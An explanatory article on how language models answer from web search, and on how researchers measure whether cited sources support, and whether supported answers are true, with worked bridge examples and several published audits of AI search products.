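# Grounding language model answers in web search results, and how reliable that grounding is

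## How a language model answers from web search

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one word or part of a word at a time, what is likely to follow the text it has received. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini can also search the web before they answer a question and base the answer on retrieved sources, which are the web pages or passages that the search returns for the model to read. Developers call this grounding. Without a search, the model answers only from what it learned in training.

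Grounding lets readers check a model's answer against a web page. The answer can still be false, because the page may be wrong or the model may misreport it.

### What a model can answer without searching

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The training program compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output) to make the actual word slightly more probable. After enough of these adjustments, the model completes "The capital of France is" correctly without looking anything up, because the fact is spread across its parameters.

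The knowledge a model gains from its training text has a cut-off date. A model whose training text ends in January cannot have learned who won an election in March. This knowledge is also uneven. Many pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, while perhaps only one gives the year a small town opened its bridge. A model that has learned nothing about the bridge will still produce fluent text when someone asks about it, and may give a plausible year that appears in no document. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations.

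Further training on newer text would move the cut-off date, but it is expensive and does little about rare facts. Search is cheaper and addresses both problems by supplying the relevant text when the user asks a question.

### From question to answer

The process starts with a decision about whether to search. According to its developer documentation, Anthropic leaves this decision to its model, Claude, which searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. Google similarly chooses when to show AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries from a location in the United States and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

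Next the model turns the question into search queries, which often differ from the user's own words. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google's systems send out several related queries at once, a technique that the company calls query fan-out. In a guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds: the queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The searching can also go in rounds. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* describes a model that makes a plan, searches, and changes the plan in the light of what it finds. (AI Mode is Google's conversational form of search.)

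A page that matches none of these queries never reaches the model. The user's phrasing can also affect the answer. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) warns that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may bring different responses.

A search engine then ranks pages for each query. It draws them from an index, a stored record of pages that its software has already visited, rather than from the live web. Google uses a page in its AI features only if the page is in its index and eligible to appear in ordinary results. Ranking combines signals of relevance and quality, and according to Popular Science, an AI chatbot may favour a little-known site over a prominent one if the little-known site fits the question better. The pages behind an AI answer can also differ from those at the top of the ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found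 that 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same query.

The system then copies text from the chosen pages into the model's context, which is all the text the model has as input while it generates an answer. The context contains the question, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and the retrieved text. Because space is limited, many systems divide pages into passages and include only those that seem relevant. Short passages keep out irrelevant material, but they can also leave out information needed to understand a sentence. For example, "It opened to traffic in 1931" is of little use if the bridge is named only in the previous paragraph and that paragraph was left out.

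Retrieved text changes the model's input, but not its parameters. The new input changes which words are probable. If it contains "1931", for example, the model becomes much more likely to write "1931". But what the model learned in training still influences every word, and the mechanism does not guarantee that the answer will follow the retrieved passage.

Last, the model writes the answer and attaches citations, which can apply to a single sentence. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model writes that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The citation for that sentence gives a Wikipedia page's address, its title and a short quotation. The quotation includes his date of birth but breaks off before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader who wants to confirm the birthplace has to open the page.

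Google says its models identify further supporting pages while generating a response. Some of the links beside sentences may therefore lead to pages the system found to back up a statement, rather than pages it drew the statement from, and Google does not indicate which are which. OpenAI warns users that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer.

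When the web has little or nothing on a question, the list of links from an ordinary search makes that obvious. Popular Science points out that a chatbot is more likely to put together an answer anyway, perhaps from its training data, and to present it confidently.

### A short history

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation in 2020 for a system that joined a language model to a searchable collection of Wikipedia passages. Two models that could use a web search engine followed. OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, browsed pages and collected quotations from them, and DeepMind's GopherCite, from March 2022, backed its answers with quoted evidence. Microsoft brought the approach to the public in February 2023 with a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, its head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty,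 told Bloomberg News that getting an answer on the internet took multiple searches and many links (Fortune, 2024). Xu and colleagues report that Google's AI Overviews spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. In May 2026, Google's chief executive reported over 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). These are the company's own figures, and the one for AI Overviews includes many people who never chose an AI answer, because the overviews appear by default. Gulf News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant hits 1 billion users* gives more than a billion monthly users for the Gemini app and a billion users across all of OpenAI's products, although not every conversation with these assistants involves a search.

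### How training shapes the answers

Search results can also play a part in training, well before any user asks a question. Some vocabulary is necessary here.

A language model that has had only its first training continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, using labels, preferences or scores that indicate which answers are better. The general term for these is training supervision. For instance, people may write example answers for the model to imitate, or compare two answers and choose the better one.

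Human comparisons are slow and costly, and training can involve millions of answers. Developers often deal with this by training a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer as input and produces a number, the reward. They fit it to a stock of human comparisons so that the answers people preferred get higher numbers. In a common version, if answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

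1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for answer A gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question, and a reward model or another scoring method scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and repeats this over many questions. Unlike a retrieved passage, which affects one conversation, this training has lasting effects on how the model answers, including when it does not search.

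This process improves the model's score, but the score may not measure quite what the developers intended. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer confident ones, the reward model will learn that preference, and reinforcement learning will then make the language model more confident, whether or not it is right more often.

For factual questions, developers can use a factuality reward, a score for how well the claims in an answer agree with evidence, which may come from a web search. In its 2025 document on AI Mode, Google reports a similar approach, using reinforcement learning to reward statements that are more likely to be accurate and are also "backed up by inputs". The document does not explain how Google calculates the reward.

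### Support, reliability and accuracy

Google's description contains two conditions, and an answer can meet one of them without the other. An invented case makes this easier to see.

Suppose someone asks an assistant when a town's bridge opened, and the search returns three pages. The town council's archive correctly gives the year as 1931. A travel blog gives 1913 because the blogger swapped two digits. The third page also gives 1913 because its owner copied the text from the blog.

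A passage supports a claim if a reader of the passage would agree that it states or implies the claim. A claim is accurate if it is true, regardless of what any source contains. The assistant might give either year and cite either the archive or the blog, so there are four possible answers.

| Year in the answer | Page cited | Does the page support the claim? | Is the claim accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
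| 1931 | Council archive | Yes | Yes |
| 1913 | Travel blog | Yes | No |
| 1931 | Travel blog | No | Yes |
| 1913 | Council archive | No | No |

A reader can catch the mistake in the last two rows by opening the cited page. The mistake is harder to catch when the answer gives 1913 and cites the blog, because the link works and the page contains what the assistant wrote. When the answer gives 1931 and cites the blog, the model might have found the right year in the archive and then attached the wrong link.

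A source is reliable on a given kind of question to the extent that finding a claim in it is evidence that the claim is true. The council's archive is probably the best place to look for the date of a public opening, but it is a poor place to find out which café near the bridge serves a good breakfast, and the blogger may well do better on that question. Archives contain typing errors too, but reliability is a matter of degree, so a single wrong date would not make this one worthless.

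A supported answer is more likely to be accurate if its source is reliable. If archives of this sort give the correct year in 95 cases out of 100, an assistant that copies years from them faithfully, without favouring the wrong ones, will also be correct about 95 times in 100. Copying doesn't make the years any more reliable than they were in the source.

Two of the three results give 1913, but one is a blog and the other copied the claim from it, so together they are no better evidence than the blog alone. An assistant that went with the majority would give the wrong year. If a developer scored answers in training by how many retrieved pages agreed with them, 1913 would also get a higher reward than the correct year.

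## When a search result supports a claim

Whether an answer counts as factually based depends on the standard. If an assistant dates the bridge to 1913 and cites the travel blog, its answer meets the most lenient standard because a page it retrieved contains that year, but fails the strictest because the year is wrong. Of the two standards in between, one requires a reliable page to support the claim, and the other requires the retrieved evidence as a whole to favour it. The table shows how all four standards apply to the three pages from the bridge example, where the council's archive gives 1931, the blog gives 1913 and the third page copies the blog.

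| Standard | Which year passes? |
|---|---|
| Some retrieved page supports the claim | Both |
| A reliable page supports the claim | 1931, if the verifier knows that the archive is the better source |
| The retrieved evidence as a whole favours the claim | 1931 if the verifier weighs the pages, 1913 if the verifier only counts them |
| The claim is true | 1931 |

### Which standard the published definitions adopt

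The most influential definition requires only that some page support the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) calls a sentence "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source with it and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the sentence. The instructions told raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that to a separate task. If a travel blog says a bridge opened in 1913, an answer that cites the blog for that date is therefore attributable even if the date is wrong.

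Rating support separately from source quality helps developers distinguish two kinds of failure. If raters marked an answer down because its source was a blog, a low score could mean that the model had misreported a page or that it had picked a bad one, and the developer would not know which to fix. Rating support is also more practical than rating truth. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which uses the same test, points out that deciding whether a statement is true is difficult for all but the simplest claims, whereas readers can check a source and draw their own conclusions.

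Google's definition for LaMDA, a dialogue model that could consult a search tool, is more demanding as written. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) takes the responses that make claims about the outside world and defines groundedness as the percentage whose claims "authoritative external sources" can support. In the evaluation, however, three crowdworkers judged whether they could verify the claims by checking "a known source", and the majority decided. What counted as authoritative therefore depended a good deal on the crowdworkers. Thoppilan and colleagues also note that grounding does not guarantee accuracy. A later section discusses what makes a page reliable.

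Some automatic checkers come closer to judging the evidence as a whole. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that searches Google for every sentence of an answer and combines the snippets from the top ten results of each search. A language model then reads all the snippets, about 186 for an average answer, and labels each claim as supported or unsupported.

Researchers can't score answers against the truth directly, so they measure accuracy with a stand-in. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measure correctness by how many items from a prepared list of key facts appear in the answer. Someone compiled that list, so it is another source that the testers have decided to trust.

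### The test, step by step

Checking whether search results support an answer begins with splitting the answer into atomic claims. "The bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry" contains two claims, and a page may support only one of them. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with any time and place needed to identify it. It leaves out personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals and advice. Rajendhran and colleagues report that an average answer of 14 sentences produces 23 claims. VeriScore calls its extraction model once for each sentence, then runs a search and calls its verification model for each claim, for a total of 60 operations that take about 100 seconds. VeriFastScore, which imitates VeriScore, extracts and verifies the claims in a single pass and is 6.6 times as fast overall.

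Splitting a summary into parts and checking each one separately can miss errors, because every part can match the source while the whole misleads. For example, the summary may put events in the wrong order or use "he" for the wrong man. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had raters judge each news summary as a whole and fail it if even one detail was unsupported.

Next, the verifier rewrites each claim so that someone can understand it without the surrounding text. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a conversation about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison, in which a system says "he was 25 years old". The rewritten claim needs a time as well as a name, because Harrison was 25 for only one year, so it becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Some sentences can't be completed this way. If a user asks how many championships Michael Jordan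 won and the system replies "it is the best team in the NBA", the test stops because nobody can tell what "it" refers to.

The raters in that study did this step before they saw the source. Rashkin and colleagues found this order crucial for keeping raters strict. People who can already see the page tend to be forgiving and use it to fill in what the system left out.

The verifier then finds a passage to compare with the claim, either on the page the answer cites or through a new search. Suppose the assistant gives the correct year, 1931, but cites the blog. A verifier that opens the cited page will fail the claim, but one that runs its own search may well find the archive and pass it. Checking the cited page shows whether a reader can rely on the link, while a new search shows whether any source it can find supports the claim.

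The last step is to decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't address it. The rating guidelines that Rashkin and colleagues published contain examples of all three. A passage that says the New York subway opened in 1904 supports an answer giving that year, but if the answer says "late 1904", the passage doesn't address the added detail. In another example, the answer lists six basketball players who each won an award four times. The passage contradicts this because it says four of them won the award three times.

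Most scoring schemes merge the last two verdicts. The guidelines list both answers as examples of "not fully attributable", and VeriFastScore has only the labels "supported" and "unsupported". Merging them loses information, because a claim that a good source contradicts is probably false, whereas a claim that the source doesn't address may be true or false. For example, in a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. The search returned nothing on the subject, and the model replaced the claim with one it had found on a museum's website, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement. The claim about Miró was wrong, since he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s, but nothing in the retrieved text contradicted it.

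### Citation recall and citation precision

The verifier has to combine these verdicts to score a whole answer. Liu and colleagues use two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. They count each sentence as one statement, though it may contain several atomic claims.

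Precision needs a rule for pages that support only part of a sentence. Such a citation counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. With F for the number of citations that give full support, P for the partial ones that meet this condition, and N for all citations in the answer:

citation precision = (F + P) / N

Here is an invented answer about the bridge, with four sentences and five citations.

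| Sentence | What the cited page contains | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Council archive: it opened in 1931 | Full |
| It replaced a ferry and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. | Local history site: it replaced a ferry | Partial |
| (same sentence) | Traffic survey: 9,000 vehicles a day | Partial |
| Its designer also built the town hall. | No citation | None |
| Workers repainted it in 2019 at a cost of £2 million. | Newspaper: workers repainted it in 2019 | Partial |
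| (same sentence) | Tourist guide: nothing about repainting | None |

The citations fully support the sentence about the opening and the one about the ferry and the traffic, so citation recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. For precision, the archive counts because it fully supports its sentence alone, and the history site and the traffic survey count because they fully support theirs together. The newspaper is accurate and relevant but does not count, because the cost of £2 million remains unsupported. Precision is (1 + 2) / 5, or 60%.

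The score depends on what is counted. The four sentences contain six atomic claims, and the cited pages support four of them, which gives 67% instead of 50%. A rater who judged the answer as a whole would fail it. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies count the same thing.

A system can also improve one measure without becoming more useful. If it cited every page on the web for every sentence, recall would probably be high, but precision would fall sharply, which is why Liu and colleagues report both. If it deleted the sentence about the designer, recall would rise from 50% to 67% with no change in the evidence.

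Rajendhran and colleagues adjust their score to discourage short answers. The score is the harmonic mean 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and b is its number of claims divided by the median number across answers, capped at 1. The score is low if either a or b is low. When the median is 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a = 1 and b = 0.25, so it scores 0.4.

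A program can make these judgements instead of a person. Huang and colleagues calculate recall and precision with an entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and use both scores as rewards when training a language model. Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, use a similar program to select well-cited answers for a language model to learn from.

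### Hard cases

Many sentences are easy to judge. The hard ones tend to be of a few familiar kinds, and the definitions differ on some of them.

Researchers disagree about whether common knowledge needs a source. For LaMDA, if three crowdworkers all knew a claim to be true, the developers treated it as common knowledge and did not expect the model to look it up. Liu and colleagues want a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another, and because a model can get obvious things wrong. Exempting common knowledge makes answers easier to read, but it also lets through any misconception that three crowdworkers share. Requiring a source for every claim avoids this, but it lowers the recall score of a system that leaves trivial sentences uncited.

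An answer may also draw a conclusion that no single page contains. Rashkin and colleagues accept some reasoning of this sort, including arithmetic. In one of their examples, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater also has to know that these are the three films of the trilogy and assume that the claim is about the versions shown in cinemas. When the facts come from two pages, the rater must also be sure that both pages are about the same thing. If one page gives the year "the bridge" opened and another names the designer of "the old bridge", the conclusion that this designer's work opened in that year follows only if both pages mean the same bridge. The rule that citations may support a sentence jointly doesn't settle this.

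A dropped qualification can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one. Aly and colleagues give an example in which a retrieved passage says that FIFA, football's governing body, recognises Pelé's 1,281 goals as the highest total by a professional. The same passage adds that a statistics foundation counts only 767 official goals and puts him third. "FIFA recognises Pelé's total as the highest" passes the test. "Pelé scored more goals than any other footballer" leaves out the dispute and should fail, even though the figure is on the page. Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to fail sentences that omit important context. They borrow a rule of thumb from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, which is to consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation. (The answer that Aly and colleagues reproduce did much worse. The model, a version of Llama 2, credited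 the 1,281 goals to Lionel Messi.)

Time causes a similar difficulty. In one of LaMDA's training examples, a draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, and the search tool returns 35. An old page probably exists with the sentence "Nadal is 31", and a rater who compared only the words would have accepted it as support. Rashkin and colleagues avoid this by tying each claim to the moment when the system makes it. "Nadal is 31" then becomes a claim about his age today, which a page written four years ago does not support. This works only if the verifier knows when the page was written. For facts that change less often, such as who runs a company, the verifier can't tell from an undated page whether the claim is still true.

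A claim based on a reported opinion needs to say whose opinion it is. Suppose a newspaper quotes an engineer who considers a bridge unsafe. The article supports "An engineer called the bridge unsafe" but not "The bridge is unsafe", because the newspaper only reported the engineer's view. An answer that leaves out the engineer changes the claim, and the reader can't ask whether the engineer had inspected the bridge. Matters of taste may not be scored at all. VeriScore's extraction rule excludes subjective opinions, so "The bridge is ugly" would never reach the verifier, while "A local critic called the bridge ugly" would.

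Claims that something does not exist are perhaps the hardest to support. Support for the answer "The bridge has never closed" could be a sentence that says so, or a complete list of closures with no entries. A search that finds no report of a closure is weaker evidence, because it may have used the wrong words or the reports may never have been put online. It also leaves the answer with no passage to cite. Some passages do rule things out. The one about the basketball award calls two players the only ones to have won it four times, which supports the claim that nobody else had done so when the page was written. Combining facts can also support a negative claim. The dates of Miró's career and of Gascoigne's exhibitions together make it very unlikely that she inspired him, although neither would be enough alone.

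### Two audits of cited answers

Liu and colleagues applied their measures to four public products between late February and late March 2023, soon after the first AI search engines appeared. They gave each product 1,450 queries, including questions people had typed into Google, new questions from a Reddit forum, how-to queries, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained annotators rated how helpful the answers were without seeing the citations, then opened the cited pages to judge whether they supported the answers' claims.

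| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

The average recall of 51.5% became the best-known result, but YouChat lowers it considerably. The other three systems averaged 65%, which still means about a third of their sentences lacked full support. Recall also depended on the question, averaging 63.4% for Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia but 44.3% for the essay questions, probably because few pages answer those directly.

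Annotators tended to rate answers with better citations as less helpful and less fluent. YouChat had the highest average helpfulness rating but the lowest recall, so a user who chose a product by how useful its answers seemed would have picked the one whose statements were least well supported. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest helpfulness rating. Liu and colleagues suggest that products which copied closely from their sources earned better citation scores but included material that didn't fit the question.

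These figures describe products from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) audited medical answers. Its system, SourceCheckup, uses a language model to split each answer into statements, then checks them against the contents of the pages the answer cites. The study tested seven models, not all of which could search the web, on 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs.

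Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their own sources. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its individual statements lacked support, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. The second figure is higher because a single unsupported statement keeps an answer from being fully supported. If each statement in a five-statement answer independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, about 83% of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. The actual share was much lower, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain answers.

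The audit measured only support, so the rate of wrong medical advice could be higher or lower.

### How often verifiers disagree

Every figure in these audits depends on human or automated judgements of whether a source supports a claim, and those judgements do not always agree. In a 2024 preprint of the medical audit, GPT-4's judgements matched those of a panel of doctors in 88% of the cases they checked.

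People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Pairs of raters trained by Rashkin and colleagues agreed in 88% to 92% of comparisons, depending on the task. Individual raters agreed less often with the verdicts that two experts reached by discussion, in 86% of cases for news summaries and 78% for answers in conversations. The experts, who were also co-authors, judged only 50 examples of each. They tended to be stricter than the raters, especially when a source was vague about whom it meant. For example, they rejected an answer the raters had accepted about a charity fund created by the musician John Mayer, where the cited passage's sentence about the fund named its founder only as "mayer". Since people differ this much, an automatic verifier that disagrees with a person in one case out of ten isn't necessarily wrong in those cases.

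Automatic verifiers also disagree with each other. Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore to reproduce VeriScore's verdicts, then compared the two on new answers. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label and 17.6% a different one, and it missed 15%. The two systems therefore disagreed on about one in five of the claims that both extracted.

VeriScore searches for each claim and VeriFastScore for each sentence, so their search results differ. That explains some of this disagreement, but probably not most of it. In another comparison, which used a somewhat different set of answers, VeriFastScore worked from the evidence VeriScore had collected, and about 18% of the shared claims still received conflicting labels. Neither figure is an error rate, because VeriScore's labels also come from a model and may be wrong.

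Averaging over many answers partly cancels out errors on single claims. The correlation between the two systems' scores was 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the average scores of whole models. A verifier good enough to rank models may therefore still misjudge many individual answers. Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. If a verifier accepts every page that mentions the right surname as support, it will overrate any model that confuses people who share a surname, however many answers it checks.

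## Why a supported answer can still be false

As the bridge example showed, an answer can have a page's support and still be false, and it can be true without that support.

### The four combinations

The table gives an example of each combination of support and truth. The answers about the brain and Red Bull come from DeepMind's GopherCite, which quotes pages it finds through Google Search. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) made up the Berlin answer as an illustration in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The answer about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma is a Google AI Overview that The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews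 are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

| Question | Answer | What the cited page contains | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What percentage of the brain does a human typically use? | All of it | An explanation that people use all of their brain | Yes | Yes |
| What does drinking Red Bull give you? | Wings | Red Bull's slogan is "it gives you wings" | Yes | No |
| What is the capital of Germany? | Berlin | Berlin has the best night-life | No | Yes |
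| A question about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame | There is no record of his induction | A list of members that includes him | No | No |

The Red Bull answer is less clear-cut than its ratings suggest. The page supports a claim about the company's slogan, not about what the drink does. The instructions also told raters to count an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that all of it was true, and not if they knew it to be false. The raters passed it anyway, although their comments suggest they could see that it wasn't literally true. They did the same when GopherCite, relying on the plot of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books. A stricter verifier would have rejected both answers.

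Judging support strictly does not help when a page sincerely makes a false claim. OpenAI's WebGPT, which searched through Bing, was asked "If you dream of doing something and make a wish, will you succeed?" and replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano, Hilton and colleagues use this answer in *WebGPT* to show that the system sometimes quoted from unreliable sources. They do not print the passage it quoted, but a page that sincerely promotes the power of thought would support the answer however strictly support is judged. GPT-3, the model OpenAI used to build WebGPT, had no search tool and answered "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative on TruthfulQA.

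### How far support and truth came apart

Menick and colleagues had people rate the same TruthfulQA answers in two ways. When raters saw the answers with their quotations, they judged 59.3% to be both supported and plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question. When they saw the answers without quotations, next to the dataset's own correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.4% to be truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible, at least 36.9% of all the answers, or more than three in five of the supported and plausible ones, were not truthful.

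The share would probably be much lower for ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite false answers. Still, searching barely improved truthfulness here. GopherCite's answers were both truthful and informative 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% for Gopher, its underlying model, without search.

Requiring a quotation was part of the problem. Several writers have debunked the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, so a system can find a passage to support the true answer. But few if any have written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that has to quote something will find more material for the false answer than for the true one.

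WebGPT did better on the same set of questions. Its best version gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, ahead of GPT-3 on both measures. Nakano and colleagues think this is because Bing filters out some poor pages and because they told their raters to prefer reliable sources. DeepMind passed pages to GopherCite regardless of their source. But the two systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that better sources explain the difference.

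A page written in good faith can also support a false answer. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study without mentioning that several other studies failed to replicate its results. The quotation is genuine, and a verifier who sees only the quotation has no reason to object.

### Oumi's study of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked the AI start-up Oumi to examine how often Google's AI Overviews are wrong and how often their sources support them. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), published in April, is the company's own account. Oumi took its queries from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. A program typed each query into Google, captured the overview, and collected the passages its citations linked to. GPT-5 then compared the overview's answer with the known one, and Oumi's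 own verifier, HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each claim.

The press accounts report 4,326 searches in total. Webb's breakdown covers 1,609 queries from the early 2026 round, when Google's Gemini 3 model wrote the overviews. Webb's number is smaller, probably because Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all linked to a specific passage it could find.

| Result under Gemini 3 | Queries | Share |
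|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews. For 158 queries, it had usable overviews from both rounds. Among these, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The rise is about eight queries and could be chance, although accuracy also rose in the larger set of searches, from 85% to 91%. The fall is about 22 queries, which is harder to attribute to chance. Gemini 3 may still misreport its sources no more often than Gemini 2 did, because if its overviews contain more claims, each overview is more likely to include an unsupported one. Webb does not give the number of claims for each version.

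The share of overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describe these figures as shares of the correct answers. In Webb's account they are shares of all 158 queries, which would be equivalent to about 42% and 60% of the correct answers.

Webb also breaks down the 4,876 individual claims in the 1,609 overviews.

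| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| In overviews that answered the query correctly | 63% | 29% |
| In overviews that answered it incorrectly | 4% | 4% |

GPT-5 judged only whether the overview answered the query, and nobody checked whether each separate claim was true, so this is not a count of the four combinations. The 4% in the lower left corner are not supported false claims. When Google was asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it named the Neuse instead of the Little River. An overview with that mistake might also state, correctly and with support, that Goldsboro is in North Carolina. A correct overview can also contain false claims. Search Engine Land mentions one that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago, a baseball pitcher, but the wrong date.

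The study therefore doesn't estimate how often a supported claim is false, and the closest it comes is a single example. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the correct year was 1986, according to the Times. The overview cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page, which The Decoder describes as containing conflicting information. If any of them gave 1987, the wrong answer was supported by a source it cited.

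Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions, with answers that Google has checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points, and leaves readers to decide whether Oumi should have tested Google's product on Google's dataset.

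The reply addresses the errors in SimpleQA reasonably well, but not the choice of questions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had failed to answer. A 9% error rate on those questions cannot be applied to all of Google's searches, though some press reports did this to estimate millions of wrong answers an hour.

The figures for support also have weaknesses. Oumi compared claims with the linked passages, so a claim would fail if its support was elsewhere on the same page. People checked HallOumi++ on only 25 accurate overviews, where it wrongly rejected about 3% and wrongly accepted none. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells tools for building models like HallOumi. The article reporting the findings advertises these tools and offers free credits. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when the article appeared, so outsiders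 could not repeat that part of the study exactly.

### Do better citations go with better answers?

About 68% of claims in Oumi's correct overviews were supported, compared with roughly half in the incorrect ones. This suggests some connection between support and accuracy, although the number of incorrect overviews was small. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the connection directly for medical questions and found almost none.

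In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. For each question, physicians had listed the points a good answer should contain and the errors it should avoid. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. They then measured the quality of the cited pages, how well those pages supported the overviews, and how well the overviews met the physicians' criteria.

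To assess source quality, they compared the cited pages with the top five ordinary results on six criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author, gives a date and discloses who paid for it. The overviews' sources scored slightly lower on four of the six. The overviews also cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer academic and government sites. The criteria measure openness about authorship and funding, so a page can meet all of them and still give bad advice.

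The public version of Oumi's verifier found support for only 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. In one unsupported statement, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that appeared on none of the cited pages. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67% to be supported, while the verifier accepted 54%. After correcting for the verifier's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements were supported, with an uncertainty range of about 45% to 69%. Oumi's own figures may be too low for the same reason, although Oumi used a newer version of the verifier.

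GPT-4.1 scored the answers against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained such a claim.

Support had almost no correlation with the combined score for accuracy and completeness (0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For short questions, the correlation was 0.06. Source quality was hardly more informative, with correlations of −0.05 for one set of criteria and 0.10 for the other. The 320 overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

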